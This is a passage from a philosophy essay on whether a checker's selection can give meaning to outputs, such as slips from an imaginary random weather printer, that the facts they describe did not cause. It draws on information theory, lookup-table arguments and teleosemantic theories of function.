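# Whether selection by a checker can give meaning to outputs that were not caused by what they describe

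## The question, and a simple device to test answers on

In philosophy, the content of a thought, sentence or signal is what it is about or says. Having content is what allows it to be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. The belief that Saturn has rings, for example, differs in content from the belief that it will snow tonight. Theories of content try to explain how patterns of ink, sound or nerve firings come to have content, and many of them start from ordinary reports. Suppose a woman at a window sees rain and writes "It is raining" on a card. The rain helped cause those words, and on a dry day she would have written something else or nothing. This is part of why anyone who finds the card can take it as a report about the weather.

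Some outputs read like reports even though nothing they describe helped produce them. A machine can combine words at random while a person discards every result that doesn't fit the facts. Reward can shape a program's answers until they suit whoever grades them. In a thought experiment, lightning creates an exact duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, called Swampman, has no past and begins to talk.

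The weather does not cause the random machine's words, but it affects which of them a checker keeps. A checker is anything that keeps some outputs, or some producers of outputs, and discards the rest. It can be a person, a machine, or a process such as natural selection. The producer is the system that makes the output, and the consumer is the system that acts on it. The question is whether an output means anything, and if so, what, when the facts explain why it was kept but not why it was produced.

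### Content, error and tracking

Philosophers usually state the content of a thought or sentence by giving its truth condition, the state of affairs that would make it true. Fodor (1984) holds in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* that a belief is the belief that it is raining because whether it is raining determines whether the belief is true. Papineau (2016) holds in *Teleosemantics* that all representations have truth conditions, including maps and pictures, although a picture's may be too dense to put into words.

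The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of why a mental state has any content at all from the question of why it has one content and not another. The debate has focused more on the second question, but for an output that began as noise, the first is at least as pressing.

Anything with a truth condition can be wrong. In an example from an older version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, crumpled paper blows past at the edge of your vision and you see it as a cat. The target of your mental state is the paper, but its content is *cat*, and this mismatch is misrepresentation. Having false content is different from having none. Suppose frost cracks a rock on a dry day and the cracks spell "It is raining". If the cracks have content, they are false, but if they have none, they are neither true nor false, even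 on a wet day.

A producer tracks a condition when what it produces depends on whether that condition holds. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, compares tea leaves with a barometer. Someone who reads your future in the leaves may get it right, but the leaves carry no information about your future unless their arrangement depends on what you are going to do. A barometer's reading does depend on the atmosphere. Dretske also describes a thermometer that reads 72°F. It carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F, but it carries none about your room, even if yours is also at 72°F.

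Dretske's definition is strict. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. One reason for demanding certainty is that anything less leaks away along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C may leave A less than 90% likely, so the information gets lost although every link passed it on. A weaker and more common notion, correlational information, asks only that one thing change the probability of another.

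Neither notion amounts to content, because information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. If the room is not at 72°F, the thermometer does not carry the information that it is. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, had already drawn this distinction in ordinary speech. Spots that mean measles have what he called natural meaning, and they cannot mean measles if the patient does not have it. Three rings on a bus's bell have nonnatural meaning, and they mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. A report can likewise be false, so tracking may be necessary for content, but it is not sufficient.

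### Three things that "meaning" can be

If someone picks up a scrap of paper with "It is raining" on it and asks what it means, they could be asking about the sentence, about a speaker, or about a state inside whatever produced the paper.

Sentence meaning belongs to a language. The English sentence "It is raining" has the same meaning whether it is written in a letter, printed in a phrase book or spoken by a parrot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes sentence meaning as what a sentence means in general, apart from any particular use.

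Speaker meaning is what somebody means by an utterance on an occasion, and on Grice's account it consists of intentions. A driver who flashes her headlights at you at night intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly for that reason. Grice tests the need for the third intention with the example of a jealous husband. If I show him a photograph of his wife with another man, it would convince him even if he had found it by accident, and Grice denies that it means anything in the nonnatural sense. If I draw the scene instead, he will believe it only if he thinks I am informing him and not doodling, so the drawing does mean something in that sense. A random process has no such intentions, so any meaning its outputs have is not the process's speaker meaning.

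A state inside the producer also has content, such as the nerve activity in someone who thinks that it is raining. This content looks more basic than the others. Papineau points out that a sentence may well get its truth condition from the thoughts that speakers associate with it, but those thoughts need truth conditions too, and if they get them from further thoughts, the explanation never ends. Some content must therefore be original, meaning that it does not come from the content of anything else. Other content is derived, such as that of "%", which people agreed to let stand for percent. Theories of original content often cover animal signals as well, such as the tail splash with which a beaver warns its neighbours, because the splash has no grammar behind it and perhaps no Gricean intention.

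Most of the dispute about checked outputs concerns original content, which is a separate question from whether the scrap of paper can take its meaning from English or from a reader.

### The argument that without tracking there is no meaning

One can argue from causal and informational theories of content that no checker can give meaning to outputs that were not caused by what they describe. Steps 1 to 5 of the argument summarize a line of thought from those theories, and steps 6 and 7 apply it to checkers.

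1. If an output means that it is raining, something must make it about rain and not about something else or nothing.
2. Resemblance cannot do this.
3. A lucky match cannot do it either.
4. What remains is how outputs of that kind come about. They are about rain because rain causes them, or because they depend on rain in some lawful way.
5. So if a producer's outputs have never depended on rain, none of them is about rain.
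6. A checker who picks among finished outputs does not change how the producer made them.
7. So a random output that a checker lets through means no more than one that nobody checked.

The case against resemblance is old. Fodor notes that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A portrait and its sitter resemble each other, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds an example from Dennis Stampe, whose work in the 1970s started the modern causal tradition. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal part in making it. Dretske uses the example of tea leaves to argue against luck.

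Step 4 needs careful wording, because a crude version of it leaves no room for false beliefs. If a belief has rain as its truth condition because rain caused it on this occasion, then it rained, and the belief is true. Fodor concludes that such a theory can assign truth conditions only where they hold. Dretske's remedy is to require the causal dependence only during learning. While a child learns to recognise dogs, the teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger the new internal state. Once the state has acquired that role, a fox in bad light can trigger it, and the child then falsely believes that there is a dog. Fodor objected that the fox would have triggered the same state had it turned up the day before the lessons ended, so we could equally say that the child learned to recognise dogs-or-foxes. He still thought that some causal theory was the best hope for a psychology of beliefs and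 desires.

The remedy matters for the puzzle even if it fails as a full theory. It allows a causal theorist to accept that an output can mean rain without being caused by rain, as long as outputs of that kind have depended on rain in the past. A purely random producer does not meet even this weaker requirement, since its outputs have never depended on rain.

Teleosemantics, at least in its best-known form, denies step 4. It is the family of theories on which content depends on functions, usually on the effects that explain why natural selection or learning favoured a trait. Papineau illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up, which is the right response to an eagle, and this is why the call means *eagle*. It would still mean *eagle* if the callers regularly gave it for fast clouds and low aircraft.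 On this view, a signal's truth condition depends on what its consumers do with it, not on what prompts its producer.

Teleosemanticists disagree about this. In Dretske's later theory, content depends on what a state has the function of indicating, which makes the input side relevant again. Denying step 4 blocks the direct inference from "nothing it describes caused it" to "it means nothing", but does not by itself show that the random output has meaning. In Papineau's own scheme, the producer still has the function of making the signal when the relevant condition holds, and it is not obvious that a random mechanism has any such function.

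### The printer

An imaginary device helps separate these issues. A sealed printer in a hut on a ridge prints one of four slips about the valley below at the moment of printing: "It is raining", "It is snowing", "It is sunny" or "It is foggy in the valley". A walker takes the slip from a tray outside and packs accordingly, so the walker is the consumer. The device has five versions, all with the same paper, ink and words.

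1. *Random and unchecked.* A randomising circuit picks each slip, and every slip drops into the tray.
2. *Random, with a checker who looks at the valley.* The same circuit picks the slips, but a person at the window compares each one with the weather. She puts a slip that fits into the tray. She shreds any other, and the printer picks again. She writes nothing and never touches the mechanism.
3. *Random, with a checker who knows only the climate.* The blinds are down. The checker has a table of how often the valley gets rain, snow, sun and fog, and she lets slips through in those proportions. She does not know what the weather is today.
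4. *Adjusted by feedback, with no gauge.* Nobody inspects slips on their way to the tray. The printer has a dial for each slip that sets how often it comes out. After each printing a supervisor who can see the valley turns that slip's dial up if the slip fitted and down if it did not. After some months the supervisor leaves, and the dials stay where they are.
5. *Adjusted by feedback, with a pressure gauge.* A tube lets outside air reach a barometer in the casing, and the printer has a separate set of dials for each reading. The supervisor adjusts whichever dial was in use, as in version 4, and then leaves.

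The causal argument implies that the slips mean nothing in versions 1 to 3, because nothing outdoors has ever affected the circuit. This includes version 2, where every slip in the tray is correct. Many people will find this conclusion easy to accept for version 1 but hard to accept for version 2, although the same circuit picks the slips in both.

Feedback complicates step 6. In version 4, the supervisor changes how the printer makes its slips, and past weather guided those changes, even though today's weather has no effect on what comes out. In version 5, outdoor air pressure affects the mechanism while it picks a slip, but rain does not. A causal theorist then has to say whether the slip is about air pressure or rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of causal theories describes a similar case. Temperature and pressure both affect the height of a column of mercury, so the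 same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and its function determines which it is.

A judge with one of these slips in hand has the following questions to answer, in this order.

1. Where does the match between slip and valley come from, if there is one?
2. Does the checking give anything a function, and is it the slip, the printer, or the printer and checker together that has it?
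3. If there is a function, does what the walker needs from the slip fix a content, and how precise a content?
4. Must the printer itself track the weather before its slips can be about the weather?
5. What if there is no history of selection at all, as with Swampman?
6. Is the meaning borrowed from English, or from a person who built, checked or read the machine?
7. How do the answers carry over to trained language models, where the producer is far more complicated than a circuit with dials?

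## Finding where the match with the world comes from

A walker who kept every slip for a year could count how many were right, but she couldn't tell from the count alone which part of the device made them right, or whether any part did. To find out, she has to follow a slip from the circuit to the tray and check at each stage whether its wording depends on the weather at that moment. She needs a measure of this dependence that is separate from the count.

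### Measuring dependence

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition of correlational information, the weaker alternative to Dretske's notion. An item *a* in state *F* carries correlational information about whether *b* is in state *G* if and only if

P(*Gb* | *Fa*) ≠ P(*Gb*).

Let *a* be the slip, *F* its wording, *b* the valley and *G* the weather there. If it rains on 70% of all days, but on 95% of the days when the slip reads "It is raining", the slip carries information about rain. It would also carry information if rain were less likely on those days than on days overall. Shea also distinguishes the probability of the condition given the signal, P(*Gb* | *Fa*), from how informative the signal is, which is the difference between that probability and P(*Gb*). The probability can be high even when the difference is zero.

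The probabilities in the definition have to come from how the world works, not from a count of past matches. A random printer has a one in four chance of matching the weather on any day, so it will match for thirty days in a row about once in 10¹⁸ tries. A record of such a month would show a perfect correlation, but the next slip would still have only a one in four chance of being right.

Shea adds that a correlation an organism can exploit must hold throughout some region for a single reason. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat starts to avoid leaves of the same colour. She is right about the leaves, but only by accident, because in leaves the colour happens to be a sign of a different poison.

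Shea's definition applies to one signal and one condition at a time. Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, gives a single figure for the whole device. It starts from the uncertainty, or entropy, of the weather *W*:

H(*W*) = −Σ P(*w*) log₂ P(*w*).

The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the average amount by which reading the slip *S* reduces that uncertainty:

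I(*W*; *S*) = H(*W*) − H(*W* | *S*).

It is zero exactly when slip and weather are independent, so that no slip changes the probability of any weather.

### The printer in numbers

Suppose the valley has rain on 70% of days and snow, sun and fog on 10% each, and that one day's weather has no bearing on the next. Before anyone reads a slip, the uncertainty about the weather is 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits, and no printer can remove more than that. Suppose also that the barometer in version 5 has only two readings, low whenever it rains and high otherwise. The table also includes a careless checker, who looks at the valley but passes 90% of the true slips and 10% of the false ones.

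| Device | Slips in the tray that are right | Information about today's weather | What the fit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unchecked | 25% | 0 bits | Luck |
| Random, checker looks and passes only true slips | 100% | 1.36 bits | Her view of the valley |
| Random, careless checker | 75% | 0.50 bits | Her view of the valley, with errors |
| Random, checker follows the climate table | 52% | 0 bits | Past weather, through the table |
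| Feedback, no gauge | 70% | 0 bits | Past weather, through the supervisor |
| Feedback, with gauge | 80% | 0.88 bits | Air pressure today, and past weather through the supervisor |

With the climate table, a "raining" slip comes out on 70% of days whatever the weather. It also rains on 70% of days, so the slip and the rain coincide on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of days. Each of the three other slips coincides with its own weather on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of days. The slips therefore match the weather on 52% of days, but they carry zero information because no slip changes the odds of any kind of weather.

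Of 400 random slips, 100 will be true on any given day. The careless checker passes 90 of those and 30 of the 300 false ones, so 75% of the 120 slips she passes are true. A "raining" slip lands in the tray on 55% of days. It raises the chance of rain to 95% and leaves 0.34 bits of uncertainty about the weather. A "snowing" slip raises the chance of snow only to 50%, because rain is so common that many of these slips are mistakes on rainy days, and it leaves 1.49 bits. The figures are the same for "sunny" and "foggy" slips. The average uncertainty left is 0.55 × 0.34 + 0.45 × 1.49 = 0.86 bits. Without a slip it is 1.36 bits, so a slip reduces it by 0.50 bits on average.

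When the printer has both feedback and a gauge, the "raining" slip is always right at the low reading, so its dial rises until the printer prints nothing else at that reading. At the high reading, that slip is always wrong, so the printer stops printing it, and each of the other three is right a third of the time. Overall, the slips are right 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 80% of the time. A "raining" slip leaves no uncertainty about the weather. Any other slip, printed on 30% of days, leaves three equally likely kinds of weather, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.48 bits, down from 1.36 before reading the slip, so the slip gives 1.36 − 0.48 = 0.88 bits of information about the weather.

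Without a gauge, the "raining" slip is right seven times in ten and each of the others once in ten. Its dial rises and the others fall until the printer prints "It is raining" every day. The printer is then right on 70% of days, only five points behind the careless checker. But a walker who knows the climate learns nothing from it, so slips can be accurate without being informative.

Conversely, if someone relabelled the slips in version 2 so that "It is snowing" came out in rain, "It is sunny" in snow, and so on through all four, every slip would be false, but the tray would still carry 1.36 bits. A walker who knew the code could pack perfectly. Mutual information doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it cannot by itself settle what a slip means.

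### Where the dependence enters

In version 2, the slips that leave the circuit carry no information about the weather, while the slips in the tray carry all 1.36 bits. The difference comes entirely from the woman, who shreds three slips on average for every one she keeps and chooses which to shred based on what she sees in the valley. If she lowered the blinds and passed slips at random, the figure would fall to zero with no change to the printer. The printer therefore tracks the weather only in combination with the checker. This limits step 6 of the causal argument, which says that a checker does not change how the producer made its outputs. The step is true if the producer is the circuit, but if the producer is whatever puts slips in the tray, the checker is part of it.

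Feedback works differently, because the supervisor has left by the time the walker picks up a slip. Today's weather can then affect the slip only through some part of the machine that today's weather affects. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. If the slip depends on the weather only through a reading *R*, then

I(*W*; *S*) ≤ I(*W*; *R*).

The barometer's reading carries 0.88 bits of information about the weather, so the slips can't carry more than that, however the dials are set. In version 4 there is no reading, so the limit is zero, however long the supervisor stays before leaving. Feedback can improve the use of an existing channel, but it can't make the slips track the weather without one. If the weather had come in long spells and the supervisor had stayed on, the dials would have followed the spells, with the supervisor as the channel.

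The 70% score in version 4 is still not a coincidence, because in a valley where snow was the most common weather, the same feedback would have produced a printer that always printed "It is snowing". Anyone who asks where a match comes from therefore has to specify whether they mean the match with today's weather or with the weather over the long run.

Version 5 also shows that a channel can carry less information than its output words express. When its slip reads "It is snowing", the chance of snow rises from 10% to 33%, but the chances of sun and fog rise by the same amount. The slip carries only the information that it is not raining. If it is about snow in particular, something other than the barometer must make it about snow.

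### A table drawn from a bin

A well-known argument about machines that seem to have minds involves the same search for a source. A lookup table stores an answer for every possible input, so a machine can find answers without working them out. A table of the products of any two numbers up to 100 needs 10,000 entries. Covering every conversation of twenty ten-word remarks with an 850-word vocabulary would take about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. Philosophers have imagined an even larger table, which lists what a particular human body would do in response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs. A body controlled by this table would write papers about its own consciousness.

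In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks whether such a giant lookup table would be conscious. Almost every table of that size yields gibberish, so one that gives human responses is enormously improbable, and Yudkowsky's rule is to ask where the improbability came from. The answer depends on how the table is supposed to have been made.

1. Someone computed the table from a description of a human brain. The papers then come from a conscious process, and the table is like a mobile phone, which can talk philosophy because there is a person at the other end.
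2. A random source filled a vast bin with tables, and something reached in and took out the human one. Neither the table nor the factory accounts for that. Yudkowsky places the consciousness in "whatever pointed to one particular already-manufactured lookup table".
3. A philosopher stipulates that the hand closed on the right table by luck. Then the stipulation did the picking, and a conscious person made it.
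4. Somebody really does draw the table by pure chance. Yudkowsky's opinion is that it would not be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

The second story works like version 2 of the printer, but on a vast scale. A random circuit is also unlikely to print a month of true slips on its own. The checker produces that run by shredding about ninety slips to get thirty true ones.

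In the fourth story, there is no source of the match to find, because nothing selected the table. Yudkowsky's verdict there must rest on the separate premise that inputs and outputs are not enough for consciousness. But if that premise is true, it also applies to the tables in the other three stories, and none of them is conscious merely because of its responses, wherever those responses came from.

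### Whether the source of the match is where the mind is

Yudkowsky compares the search to a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played with his father. A toy moves because a boy wound its spring, the boy could wind it because he had eaten, and his food grew because the sun shone. The toy is still what crosses the floor, even though its motion comes from the sun. Similarly, the checker's view of the valley explains why the slips in the tray are true, but this does not mean that only the checker's judgment is about the weather. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post makes a similar complaint, using the case of a table whose conscious maker dies as soon as the table is finished. Tracing the table's responses back to a dead person does not settle whether the table is conscious.

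Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, had already separated the two issues. In Block's example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour, and a simple machine searches the list for a reply to whatever a judge types. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. The programmers explain why the machine looks clever, but Block considers it unintelligent because of the elementary way it processes information. A footnote adds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, a reply by Ben-Yami, finds the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings, but this diagnosis doesn't depend on who or what made the list either.

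The search for the source of a match also needs a stopping point. If a machine's intelligence always belongs to whoever made it, no machine could have any of its own, and one might say the same of children and their parents. Block answers that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would own its results. But when the list-searching machine makes a pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. By this test, version 2 of the printer relays the judgment of the checker, who looked at this slip and this valley and found that they agreed. Version 5 does not relay the supervisor's judgment, because the supervisor never saw today's slip or today's weather. The test gives a reason to credit the match to one part rather than another, though this hardly makes the printer in version 5 intelligent.

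### Could the table itself have a mind?

Many of the replies to Yudkowsky reject the assumption that a table could not be conscious. One commenter asks whether consciousness is supposed to depend on how a thing was made, even when the results are physically identical. Another reasons that a large enough table can replace any process, so anyone who thinks a process can be conscious must allow that a table can. But the table reproduces only the process's outputs, so this argument assumes that nothing else matters, which is the point in dispute.

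A reply headed *Otherwise even a GLUT would be conscious, right?* offers a better argument. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is little more than a small table of rules with a memory. If such a machine could simulate the whole universe, people included, then something very like a lookup table could be conscious, unless consciousness depends on that small difference in structure. Others in the exchange answered that the simulated people might have no experiences. Denying that a table can be conscious also has drawbacks. Corbin (2008) denies it in a mailing-list post, *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, but has given up strict functionalism, roughly the view that a system's functional organisation is all that matters for having a mind.

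McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the lookup table would have whatever mental states are had by a program that accurately models a human mind, leaving aside conscious experience. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its beliefs and replying. If the conversation can last only an hour, a compiler can "unroll" the loop into a branching series of if-statements that covers every possible remark. The result is equivalent to the lookup table. No step changes the program's behaviour or requires any thought from whoever carries it out, and McDermott finds no step at which the program would lose its mental states.

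The argument shows that a table need not be a recording of somebody else's thoughts. It is less convincing as a proof that the table has thoughts, because many small changes can add up to a large one, and these remove all the working out that Block thinks matters. McDermott also refuses to count a table that actors made by recording every possible conversation, because it would only pass on the actors' mental states. Yet that table and the compiled one could be identical, entry for entry. If they differ in mental states, then how a table was made matters after all. If they don't, McDermott had no need to exclude the recorded one.

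The size of a lookup table limits how often this could come up in practice. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, the blogger julianrdcosta calculates that a full table for Pythia 12B, a fairly small language model of about 40 gigabytes, would need 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. Data centres covering every planet in the galaxy could store only a negligible fraction of that. So anyone who meets fluent answers in real life can infer that some nontrivial structure produced them. The post is a reply to Erik Hoel, who had argued from the possibility of such a table that language models are not conscious. A response beneath it, apparently Hoel's, says that a counterexample to a theory does not have to be something one could build. The two points are compatible, because the calculation rules out meeting such a table in practice but leaves open what one would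 be if it existed.

In the reply to Yudkowsky most relevant to checkers, a commenter accepts the search for the source of the improbability but disputes that it must end at a mind. The commenter points out that life began with something like a lucky draw, and that evolution supplied the rest of the improbability until conscious creatures existed. This required an optimiser or a great deal of luck, but no mind. Whatever selects an item from the bin could therefore be a process like natural selection, which involves no understanding of what it selects.

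## Deciding whether the checking gives anything a function, and which one

Natural selection is mindless, but biologists still say that hearts are for pumping blood and that a heart that cannot pump is defective. If natural selection can give a heart a function, a checker might give one to a slip of paper or to the machine that printed it. Teleosemantics explains content in terms of functions, so anyone who concludes that nothing in the printer's hut has a function cannot use the theory to attribute content to anything there.

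### Functions as effects with a history

A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is its function. Garson (2016) says in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a theory of function has to distinguish functions from such lucky accidents. It also has to make sense of how biologists cite a trait's function to explain why the trait exists, and allow a trait to have a function it cannot perform, as a broken arm does.

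A trait's function can help explain why the trait exists if the function is something the trait did in the past that helped it get passed on. Garson's example is the hypothesis that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. If striped zebras once suffered fewer bites than plain ones and left more offspring, then what stripes did in the past helps explain why zebras have them now. The flies that a zebra will repel tomorrow cannot explain its stripes, because that would be explaining a cause by its own effect.

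Larry Wright turned this idea into a general formula in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the function of X is Z if and only if

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it results in Z.

The formula assigns functions to too many things. Shea mentions a small rock that stays in place on a river bed by holding up a larger one, and a leaking gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to fix it. Neither has a function in the way a heart does. The first clause also makes malfunction hard to explain. A heart that cannot pump does not have pumping as a consequence, so it is hard to see how pumping could be its function.

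Later theorists dropped the first clause and required a process of selection. Karen Neander's 1991 definition for physiology is, roughly, that an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped ancestors pass on their genes and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, gives a shorter version, in which an effect is a trait's function exactly when past selection of the trait depended on its producing that effect. Thumping is not the heart's function, because silent hearts would have spread just as well.

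On this account, a trait can malfunction because its history determines its function, even when its present condition prevents it from performing that function. A heart in cardiac arrest therefore still has the function of pumping. Teleosemantics needs this distinction between having a function and performing it to explain how outputs can be false.

### Discarding single outputs

Suppose it is raining, and the woman in version 2 of the printer is checking slips against the weather in the valley. She shreds "It is sunny" and "It is foggy in the valley", then puts "It is raining" into the tray. The slip is there because it fits the weather. This resembles Wright's second clause, except that fitting the weather is not something the slip did. Its only relevant effect before it reached the tray was that the woman read it and approved. If its function were to get her approval, the slip would already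 have performed it and could no longer fail at anything.

Earlier slips don't give this one a function either. If every slip last year had been false, or if walkers had ignored them all, this one would still have reached the tray. Papineau's formula requires a past in which things of this kind survived because of what they did, but the woman judges each slip independently of earlier ones.

In a later article, Garson accepts that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but doubts that it explains why one particular zebra, Amadi, has them. Amadi's stripes come from inheritance and development. By Garson's reasoning, the woman's checking explains why the tray holds true slips and no false ones, but only the circuit explains why this slip reads "It is raining". Some philosophers think selection does explain the individual case when the animals compete strongly enough.

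The circuit gains no function from the woman's checking, since nothing she does alters it. It is not broken when it prints "It is sunny" in the rain. The printer and the woman together are a better candidate for having a function, if something has selected the pair. Suppose a walking club runs a dozen such huts from one budget. Each spring it closes the huts whose slips left walkers badly equipped and spends the money on the others. A hut still open after ten years is open because it put true slips in its tray. Producing true slips is therefore the hut's function, and a false slip in the tray is a failure even if the circuit works perfectly. This function comes from the club's repeated choices among huts, and the woman's choices among slips are part of how a hut performs it.

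### Keeping types of output

In the next case, a cabinet of engraved plates replaces the circuit, and the printer picks a plate at random each day. A keeper asks returning walkers how they fared, then melts down the plates whose slips served them badly and copies those that helped. It rains in the valley on 70% of days, so walkers who read "It is raining" and take waterproofs are usually glad of them. After some years, most of the plates carry that sentence.

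This arrangement suits the theory of Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is one of the founding works of teleosemantics. Millikan requires copying, and she counts one thing as a copy of another if it resembles the original because of the original's features, so that a difference in the original would have made a difference in the copy. A photocopy meets this condition, but a child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because a child whose parents had both lost their left arms would still be born with two arms. Arms and hearts get their functions indirectly, through the copied genes that build them.

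Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, quotes Millikan's full definition. In simpler words, a member *m* of a family of copies (or of things that copied mechanisms produce) with a shared character C has the direct proper function F if and only if

1. some ancestors of *m* did F;
2. partly because C caused F in those ancestors, C and F went together across a group that included them and also things without C; and
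3. this correlation helps explain why *m* exists, for instance because it led to the copying of *m*'s ancestors.

Today's slip meets all three conditions. Earlier slips with the same wording made walkers take waterproofs because of that wording, and slips with other wordings did not. The keeper cast the present plate for that reason. So the slip itself has the function of getting walkers to take waterproofs. A smudged slip that nobody can read has the same function but fails to perform it. Requiring rivals without C also excludes cycles that merely repeat. The Earth's position and speed last year led to the same position and speed this year, but nothing selected among differently moving Earths.

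The printer picked today's plate at random, with no input from the weather, but this does not affect the slip's function. An output can have a function even if its producer tracks nothing. Having a function depends on whether what happened to past outputs influences which outputs exist now.

### Adjusting the producer

In versions 4 and 5 of the printer, a supervisor's feedback sets the dials, and nothing is copied. Trial-and-error learning works the same way, but Millikan counts it as copying because she treats each repetition of a behaviour as a copy of the last. Garson finds it more natural to say that one disposition outlasts its rivals, which he calls differential retention, and he proposes that this is enough to give the disposition a function. On his 2016 definition, a trait's function is whatever it did that made it leave more copies than its rivals in the same population, or outlast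 them.

Roloff discusses one of Garson's examples, an octopus with a nerve cell that fires when a crab appears. The cell connects to two others, one that triggers attack and one that triggers retreat, and at first the connections are equally strong. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the connection to attack. From then on the octopus usually retreats. The surviving connection is there because it causes retreat, so its function is to cause retreat from crabs.

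Garson also cites experiments from the 1960s in which researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the following months, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. This shift did not occur when both eyes were covered, so disuse alone cannot explain why cells stopped responding to the covered eye. The connections from the open eye drive out the others, and they survive because they carry visual information. Garson argues that anyone who accepts selected-effect functions for hearts should accept them for these connections, because the history of selection explains why they are there just as it does for hearts, even though no copying is involved.

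Millikan can also account for such cases through derived functions. Natural selection favoured the brain's general capacity to rewire itself, and whatever that capacity produces in doing its job has a derived function. This helps answer the complaint that Millikan's theory leaves new traits without functions, which Roloff attributes to Krohs and Garson in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Garson accepts derived functions but sees no reason to appeal to them when the connection has its own history of selection.

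### Rocks on a beach

Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach until only the hard ones remain. If lasting longer is enough for a function, the hardness of those rocks seems to have one, yet a hard rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Tim Lewens used a similar case, in which currents sort pebbles by size along a shore, to argue that there is no principled line between selection and mere sorting, and that philosophers therefore give too much weight to talk of functions.

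Garson replied that selection happens within a population, whose members affect each other's chances, but how fast one rock erodes makes no difference to the next rock. Neander countered with a pile in which hard rocks grind down soft ones. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, while members of a population interact with many others. Peter Schulte then suggested a rockfall, and Brandon Conley a rock tumbler, in which every rock hits many others.

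Schulte also suggested a remedy, based on the fact that a rock gains nothing by grinding down its neighbour, whereas a mouse that reaches the food first gains exactly what the slower mouse loses. In the later article, Garson adapts this idea to allow cooperation as well as competition. He now defines a population as a collection of things of the same type that affect each other's prospects because their use of a common resource affects each other's ability to use it. Rocks in a tumbler share no such resource, so they are not a population under this definition.

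The repeated repairs may suggest that Garson is fitting the definition to the examples. Roloff thinks that Garson's side still lacks a working notion of a population, and that functions from mere persistence are at best a marginal case because they explain less. Pierrick Bourrat would rather accept that the rocks have uninteresting functions than try to exclude them. But requiring copying does not exclude the odd cases either. Clay crystals may go through something like natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that clones ball bearings, favouring smooth ones because they drop into a gap more easily, though few people would say that a rough bearing is malfunctioning.

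The case for functions is stronger for the printer's dials than for the rocks. Each printing yields one slip, so when one dial goes up, the others' share of the printings shrinks. The dials compete for printings much as the kitten's connections compete for cells. However, Garson's revised definition may still be too permissive about single slips. Suppose the printer produced a hundred slips at once and the woman kept one. The slips would compete for one place in the tray, and under the definition as written, the winner would have a function even though it had done nothing except pass the check.

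### Stabilized functions and task functions

Shea avoids a single formula like Wright's and lists the processes that count. An output F of a system S is a *stabilized function* of S if and only if something has systematically stabilized the production of F in at least one of these ways:

1. producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F;
2. producing F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F;
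3. S is an organism, and producing F contributed directly to its persistence.

The word "directly" picks out one link in a chain of effects. When a monkey reaches for a grape, both the arm movement and the grape help keep it alive, but only getting the grape does so directly. The word "systematically" excludes accidental benefits. A behaviour that happens to do some good once, for no general reason, does not begin to acquire a function. If a supervisor sneezes and knocks the "foggy" dial upwards, that does not give the setting a function. The definition also includes only benefits that have already occurred. Almost any behaviour would be useful in some circumstances, so counting possible future benefits would produce far too many functions.

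A stabilized function is not yet enough for Shea's theory of representation, which requires a *task function*. F is a task function of S if and only if

1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant external conditions, which makes F a *robust* outcome; and
2. either F is a stabilized function of S, or someone has intentionally designed S to produce F.

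A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere. It fails the first condition because it doesn't respond to any input and would shake the same way on flat ground.

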